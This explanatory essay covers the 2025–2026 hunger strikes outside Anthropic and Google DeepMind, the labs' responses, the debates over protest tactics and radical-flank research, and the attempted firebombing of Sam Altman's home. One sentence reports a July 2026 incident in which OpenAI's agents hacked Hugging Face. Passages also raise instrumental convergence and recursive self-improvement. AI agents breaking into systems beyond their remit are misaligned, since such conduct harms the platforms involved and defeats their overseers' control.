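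Trazzi, who was interviewing Elmore, pointed out that safety researchers had started to make progress once they had large language models to work with. That is a good reason for safety researchers to want the newest models, which are easiest to access at a lab. Also, if everyone who is worried leaves the labs, the people who remain may be those who worry least. But Trazzi agreed with Elmore that researchers had not made the progress they needed. If their work inside the labs mainly helps the companies build stronger models sooner, it may do more harm than good.

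Most of what is known about staff reactions comes from the strikers. Trazzi said during the fast that people on the street had been supportive, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, the post that introduced his 22-minute documentary, Trazzi (2026) says that the protest "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". He gives no names or numbers there, and private sympathy does not mean that employees would refuse to work on a model.

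Two Anthropic researchers later left with public warnings, though nothing links either departure to the hunger strikes. Morgan reported in February 2026 that Mrinank Sharma, who had led the company's safeguards research team, had written to colleagues that "the world is in peril" from AI and a series of other crises. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026.

### How the companies responded

Amodei did not answer Reichstadter publicly, and about two weeks into the fast, SF Standard reported that Anthropic had not publicly responded to it either. No outlet reported a public reply from Hassabis to Trazzi and Sheremet. A week before the two arrived, DeepMind had responded in some detail to 60 parliamentarians who accused it of breaking its safety promises. But the parliamentarians wanted information about testing, which DeepMind could supply without changing its plans, while the hunger strikers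 wanted a promise about whether it would keep building frontier models.

Both chief executives have since said that a slower pace would be better. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it might be good to go slightly slower than the labs were predicting, "so that we can get this right societally". Amodei said, "I would prefer that." On another panel, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Both men said they could not slow down alone, and Amodei said it was very hard to make an agreement enforceable.

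Hassabis's reply is the closest either leader has come to the pledge Trazzi wanted. Hassabis said he would probably advocate a pause, but did not promise that DeepMind would halt. He was also answering a question about every country as well as every company, a condition much harder to meet than Trazzi's.

There is no evidence that the fasts prompted the remark, and Hassabis had given similar reasons for hesitating before. He told an interviewer that he had not signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because "you need the whole world to pause, including China", and asked who would have monitored it. He also argued that a pause could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving during a long moratorium and far more people would be able to build powerful AI when it ended. At present, he said, there are only a few leading developers, and they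 know one another. The question he was asked in Davos assumed that every country and company would take part, which removed his main objection.

Albergotti (2026) reported that month, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that a retreat from open research and shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory were limiting how quickly AI could advance. Hassabis was also content with this slower pace: "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast."

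Anthropic went further on 4 June 2026, in a post called "When AI Builds Itself". It said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and safety research could keep up. Claude, its AI model, was already writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's systems. Anthropic warned that people might be more likely to lose control of AI if it began to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company offered arms control treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Anthropic said that all the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

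Anthropic had therefore recognised the verification problem that Trazzi's pledge left open, but had not solved it. It wanted the option to pause but did not promise to use it, and it did not answer questions about how a pause would work. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down" and that a pause had no chance of happening. The timing gave sceptics reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before. But Amodei had already said in Davos that he would prefer a slower pace, so the company did not invent the position for its investors.

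### The hunger strikes of 2026

Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall, where Stop AI had begun to demonstrate that summer.

On 23 November, four days after Anthropic went public, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside its headquarters. His main demand was that Anthropic "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and he held a sign that turned the initials into "really stupid idea". Anthropic had told investors earlier that month that its technology had passed a threshold that would require precautions against RSI, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026).

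Callender published eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes them all. Four depended on Anthropic or on governments:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every one of its products.
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.
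- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI in the United States.

He would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set, if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions, or if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours.

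The warning label would have been by far the easiest of the four demands for Anthropic to accept, and it needed nobody else's agreement. Callender wanted it to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown may be useful to AI systems with very different goals. He also wanted it to point users to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had already warned investors of existential risks, so the label would have given customers much the same warning in blunter words. But the label alone would not have slowed any research, so it was a much smaller request than stopping RSI. Callender said that if Anthropic agreed, he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

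A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with him around a table set with empty plates. Callender said that several Anthropic employees he had spoken to were sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). As with the London fasts, the only account of those conversations comes from the striker. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on 2 December that Callender was still outside the building, on the tenth day of his fast.

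## Did other AI safety advocates think the tactics were wise?

Many people who shared the hunger strikers' fear of extinction thought the fasts were a mistake. Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI safety nonprofits and had criticised the publicity for the 2024 protest at OpenAI, made the most detailed case against the fasts, in an online exchange while they were under way in September 2025. He objected to the tactic and had no wish to protect Anthropic. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, he accused the company of lobbying against regulation and told its employees to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics.

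### Could a fast move a lab?

Samin accepted that hunger strikes can be powerful, but he thought they needed a demand that the public already considers just, a target who can grant it and will look like a villain for refusing, a sound strategy and a body of supporters. A few outsiders asking a company to abandon its main business did not meet those conditions. He also thought a fast was a poor way to explain an unfamiliar danger, because it shows how strongly someone believes that AI may kill everyone but gives a passer-by no reason to believe it.

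Michaël Trazzi, who was himself fasting outside Google DeepMind, replied that the criticism applied mostly to Guido Reichstadter's strike at Anthropic, and Samin agreed. Trazzi thought DeepMind could realistically grant his request for a conditional pause pledge. Samin suggested instead asking Demis Hassabis to call on governments to stop everyone. That demand would have been better in one respect, because only governments could force the other labs to comply.

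They also disagreed about publicity. Samin said that American media rarely give hunger strikes much coverage. Trazzi pointed to two articles in Business Insider and three interviews he had given in the past day. Samin replied that he would change his mind somewhat if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) lists Futurism and The Verge among other outlets that covered the fasts, and Trazzi later added The Telegraph and Sky News. The strikers clearly got attention, but a list of outlets doesn't show whether readers found them persuasive or odd.

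One participant argued that attention to AI risk was worth having as long as it was not totally hostile, and that activists could achieve a lot by checking that they were getting noticed, that the response was generally positive and that they were not lying or breaking the law. Samin called attention a very bad thing to aim for, since crackpots get it too. He wanted campaigners to rely on sound arguments and accurate predictions, which set them apart from crackpots.

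Few lab employees have said publicly what they thought of the fasts. According to another participant, Trazzi reported talking to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, then a prominent researcher there, who was "vaguely sympathetic". The participant had opposed the fast but became somewhat more favourable after hearing this. Samin was unmoved, because some DeepMind staff were already very worried about extinction and still went to work.

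### Making a villain of the target

Trazzi denied casting Hassabis as a villain. Samin answered that a hunger strike does this even if the striker doesn't intend it, because it works by making someone look cruel for letting another person suffer. Another participant asked whether any protest avoids implying that its target is doing wrong, especially when the alleged wrong is causing human extinction. Samin replied that a hunger strike, unlike most protests, attacks the character of the person who made a decision rather than the decision itself.

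A third participant was willing to accept that, arguing that the heads of AI companies might deserve it if they had not seriously checked whether their products could kill everyone. But Samin pointed out that a fast is no evidence that they failed to check. If they ignore a hunger striker outside their offices, that may be evidence that they are unsympathetic, and both Amodei and Hassabis stayed silent in public. Elliot Callender, who began fasting outside Anthropic in November 2026, was open about using this pressure. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that he said it would be bad press for the company if he had to continue for more than 40 days.

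### Risking a life

Samin's strongest objection was that people who believe they can trade their lives for a better chance of human survival are usually wrong, so they should assume they have made a mistake, particularly when others who share their values think so. He had spoken to Reichstadter before the fast and came away thinking that Reichstadter was "vibe-protesting", by which he meant doing what felt proper in an emergency without a careful theory of change.

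One commenter replied that they were willing to die to reduce the risk of extinction by even a fairly small percentage. Samin said he was too, but he did not believe these fasts reduced the risk.

Trazzi had thought about this more than "vibe-protesting" suggests. A comment under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, evidently his, explains why Anthropic might be a better target than the less cautious OpenAI. Many Anthropic employees cared about safety and might start arguing among themselves. Amodei had spoken publicly about the danger and would look inconsistent if the company treated a striker badly. Its leaders also seemed more likely to grant a meeting, and other strikes might follow at other labs. Samin considered these reasons superficial, but they were specific enough to check. The last came true within days, when Trazzi himself began fasting in London, but the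 Anthropic strike did not lead to a meeting with Amodei.

Another acquaintance had tried to talk Trazzi out of the hunger strike, arguing that DeepMind could safely ignore him if he was not willing to die, and should still ignore him if he was, in which case his death would also deprive the cause of someone useful. This is a good argument against fasting to coerce a company, but it has less force against fasting to attract publicity or recruits. Trazzi's main answer was that other people might join in, and Denys Sheremet did. A critic replied that new strikers who were unwilling to die would add no pressure, while any who were willing would be taking a greater risk than Trazzi, who had recruited them.

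Others worried that people would imitate the fasts. One commenter thought the Anthropic fast was closer to delusional self-harm than to protest, and reported a post about it to the forum's moderators, arguing that publicity would encourage others to hurt themselves for the same attention. The fasts did spread from one person to the next, which Trazzi had hoped for and the commenter had feared, and Trazzi's ended after he fainted. The commenter was also confident that the strikes could achieve almost nothing, but had little evidence for this. Another participant, who had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, said that fellow effective altruists dismissed protest too quickly, but was very uncertain whether the research applied to hunger strikes.

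### Would protesters discredit everyone else?

There was also a wider dispute over whether AI safety should become a mass movement at all. In September 2025 the writer Anton Leicht argued that it should not, because simplistic slogans would take over and "perceived crackpot protesters" would damage the reputation of more reasonable organisations. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a similar worry from Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI. Nguyen expected that an alliance with the broader opposition to AI would fill up with passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

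Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, replied that technical and policy experts underestimate the public. She had more sympathy for the fear that AI would become a partisan issue. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, also sympathised with that fear. He had worked in environmental policy and wanted AI to avoid the partisan split over climate change "at all costs". He still favoured a broad movement, partly because he thought climate campaigners had learned not to let an industry set the terms of debate.

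Others wanted protests to be disruptive as well as large. Waging Nonviolence (2025) published an argument for modelling an AI movement on the climate movement. It credited Extinction Rebellion's 2019 disruption of central London with getting Parliament to adopt the language of a "climate emergency". Trazzi told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He thought companies responded to people who came every day and were "actually being annoying".

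Leicht fears that a movement's more extreme groups will reduce support for its moderate ones, while those who favour disruption hope they will increase it. This influence is called the radical flank effect, a term the sociologist Herbert Haines coined after studying donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He found that white donors gave more to moderate groups as radical ones became prominent. Rogers gave the more recent example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular and, the group itself said, had failed. Her organisation still credits them with drawing attention to home insulation and helping moderate groups win policy changes.

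### What experiments and surveys have found

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on protests they called extreme, meaning harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a psychology news site. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its cause. They tended to see the tactics as immoral and so identified less with the protesters, largely regardless of their earlier views on the issue. The researchers still suggested that a little-known movement might start with more extreme action and moderate it later.

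Two of the same researchers then tested how radical tactics affect support for moderate groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, had 2,772 people read about two invented groups in the same movement. One group was always moderate, and the other used either peaceful or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the other group was radical and 5.01 when it was peaceful. In the climate experiment, which used a different scale, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations, below what researchers usually call a small effect. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

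Radical tactics reliably helped the moderates, but a radical agenda did not. If that holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look reasonable, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not.

The best evidence from a real campaign comes from Just Stop Oil, whose members blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. Ostarek and colleagues published the research in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* gives a bigger increase, from 50.4% to 53.7%,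 but this measures support for Friends of the Earth's goals. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has a reason to prefer the bigger increase.

A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, and the survey had no comparison group that missed both events, so the summit might explain the overall rise. It is a less obvious explanation for the link with awareness of Just Stop Oil, which is the better evidence for a radical flank effect. People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil were slightly less supportive of climate policies, though this relationship was not statistically significant.

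Most of these findings are compatible because they measure different things. A driver stuck on the M25 can dislike Just Stop Oil, think better of Friends of the Earth by comparison and keep the same opinion of carbon taxes. Two other studies are consistent with this. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research by Nylund and colleagues on 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, which found that disruption put people off the activists but not the cause. A survey experiment by Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals.

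In a critique of *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, offers another way to reconcile the results. Every participant in an experiment sees a protest, but outside the laboratory a disruptive protest reaches far more people than a polite one. It might therefore persuade fewer of the people who see it and still win more supporters overall. This is possible only if seeing the protest makes people more supportive than seeing nothing would. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which tactics such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for both the activists and climate policies compared with a control condition. More extreme tactics reduced support further. The experiment also found no benefit for a moderate group, which directly contradicts Simpson and colleagues, and the difference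 in what the studies measured does not explain the contradiction.

This evidence may not apply to a few people protesting outside an office. More than nine in ten British adults told YouGov they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and a radical group can hardly make a moderate one look better to people who have heard of neither. The public may also confuse the two groups. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents convince people that the radicals and moderates are one group, a particular danger for PauseAI and Stop AI because their names are so similar.

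The tactics differ too. Participants in the two radical flank experiments read about activists who doused meat trucks in blood or threw stones at employees' cars. A hunger striker harms only himself, and the office whose doors Stop AI chained in February 2025 was closed for the weekend. The research gives more reason to worry about a long blockade of a working office than about a fast. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment or before-and-after survey on an AI protest. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2025 that 72% of people in Britain would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier, but people who want regulation may still dislike the protesters who demand it.

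### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The accused, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

He had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server two years before and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

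Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that the danger lay in their message. She accepted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence, but argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can still radicalise young, anxious followers. This is plausible, because someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may decide that almost anything is justified. But it would be strange to keep quiet about a possibly real danger just because a listener might react violently. Lab leaders, including Altman, have also warned of extinction, so protesters are not the only source of the fear.

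Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought instead that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly supported her view. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, and that ignoring today's critics could breed similar resentment. He also thought it was wrong to blame attacks on the existence of campaign groups.

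Sam Kirchner's case fits poorly with Sizemore's argument, because having an outlet apparently did not keep him committed to nonviolence. He had helped found a nonviolent group, but Goldman reports that he allegedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during the dispute in which he is accused of assaulting a colleague. Because he belonged to a group, however, other people noticed the change and could warn the public, which is less likely when someone becomes radicalised alone. Neither case can show whether protest groups make violence more or less common overall.

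### Opinion in late 2026

By November 2026, people well outside the protest groups were publicly condemning the labs. On the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement calling on people to curb the company's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, a co-founder of xAI, a co-founder of Hugging Face, Nobel laureates and Fields medallists.

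Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. Reichstadter had made similar demands outside the company's office 14 months earlier, though he wanted it to stop far more than self-improvement research. The institute funds PauseAI, so its criticism of the labs was unsurprising, but its announcement did not ask anyone to fast or block a door.

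Advocates supported harsh words more than drastic action. Pho reported on 2 December a gap between their sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Even lawful protest drew limited support from them. In *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, one advocate complained that almost no major AI safety organisation had tried activism or coalition-building, and that only slightly more than 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington.

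Advocates may be sincere about the danger despite this gap. Samin said he would die to reduce it slightly, but he opposed the fasts because he thought they would not work. Others believe they can do more from inside a lab. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.
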